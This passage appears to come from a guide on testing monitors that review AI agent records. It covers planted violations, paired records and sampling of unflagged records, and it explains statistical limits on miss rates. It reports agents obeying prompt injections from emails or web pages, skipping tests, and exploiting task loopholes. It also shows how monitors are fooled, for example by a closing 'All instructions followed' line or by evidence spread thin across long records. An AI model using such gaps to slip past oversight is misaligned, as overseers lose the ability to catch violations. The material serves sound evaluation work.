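The controlled edits that exposed weaknesses in factual consistency checkers can be adapted for monitors. In the example of an agent that may install an update only if the tests pass, the edits might be:

| Test | Change to the record | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired records | The agent runs the tests successfully in one version and skips them in the other | Flag only the second version |
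| Benign edits | Rename files or reword the agent's comments | Same verdict |
| Irrelevant additions | Add routine work, or a closing line such as "All instructions followed" | Same verdict |
| Scattered evidence | Put thousands of words between the instruction and the installation | Same verdict |

Paired records show whether a monitor responds to the violation itself or to something that often accompanies it. Pramod and colleagues used records in which an email or web page contained a malicious instruction, which the agent obeyed in some versions and refused in others. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, because the malicious text was present either way. The researchers also inserted harmless requests between the steps of harmful tasks to test the effect of irrelevant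 additions.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,505 pairs of bad and benign responses to the same requests. For some pairs, they added a misleading hint to a question. To separate the hint's influence from ordinary mistakes, they kept only cases where the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. Among the 22 models they tested as monitors, those that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms. Asking a monitor to quote evidence reduced misses on openly harmful responses but sharply increased false alarms. A team should therefore repeat the tests after changing the monitor's prompt.

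Planted cases cannot reveal violations nobody thought of, so people also need to read records the monitor did not flag. Random sampling is slow when violations are rare. In the opening example, the 7,940 unflagged records contain 20 violations, and a random sample of 300 would have a 46% chance of missing them all. Reading more of the records that scored just below the threshold should find more violations, but some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because the kinds of violation a monitor fails to recognize would be there.

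Two people should read each record without seeing the monitor's verdict. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 conversations. The readers disagreed about eight, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a real defect.

The tests also have to be repeated when the monitored model changes, as Fiedler's results suggest. Guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommend documenting limits for both kinds of error, and setting new thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. Old planted cases remain useful for comparison, but a new model may break the rules in different ways, so the test set also needs cases based on the new model's behaviour.

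### What zero misses can establish

If a monitor catches all 300 violations planted in a test, we can be about 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such violations. A monitor with a 1% miss rate would have only a 4.9% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of catching all 300. More generally, zero misses in $n$ cases puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about $3/n$.

This assumes 300 independent cases. If they are slight variations on ten scenarios, and the monitor either catches or misses every version of a scenario, the sample size is effectively ten and the upper limit is 26%. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flags every record would pass it.

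Above all, the limit applies only to the kinds of violation that were planted. After Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to detect insecure code, its miss rate on new examples fell from 59% to zero. But the same monitor missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited a loophole in its task.
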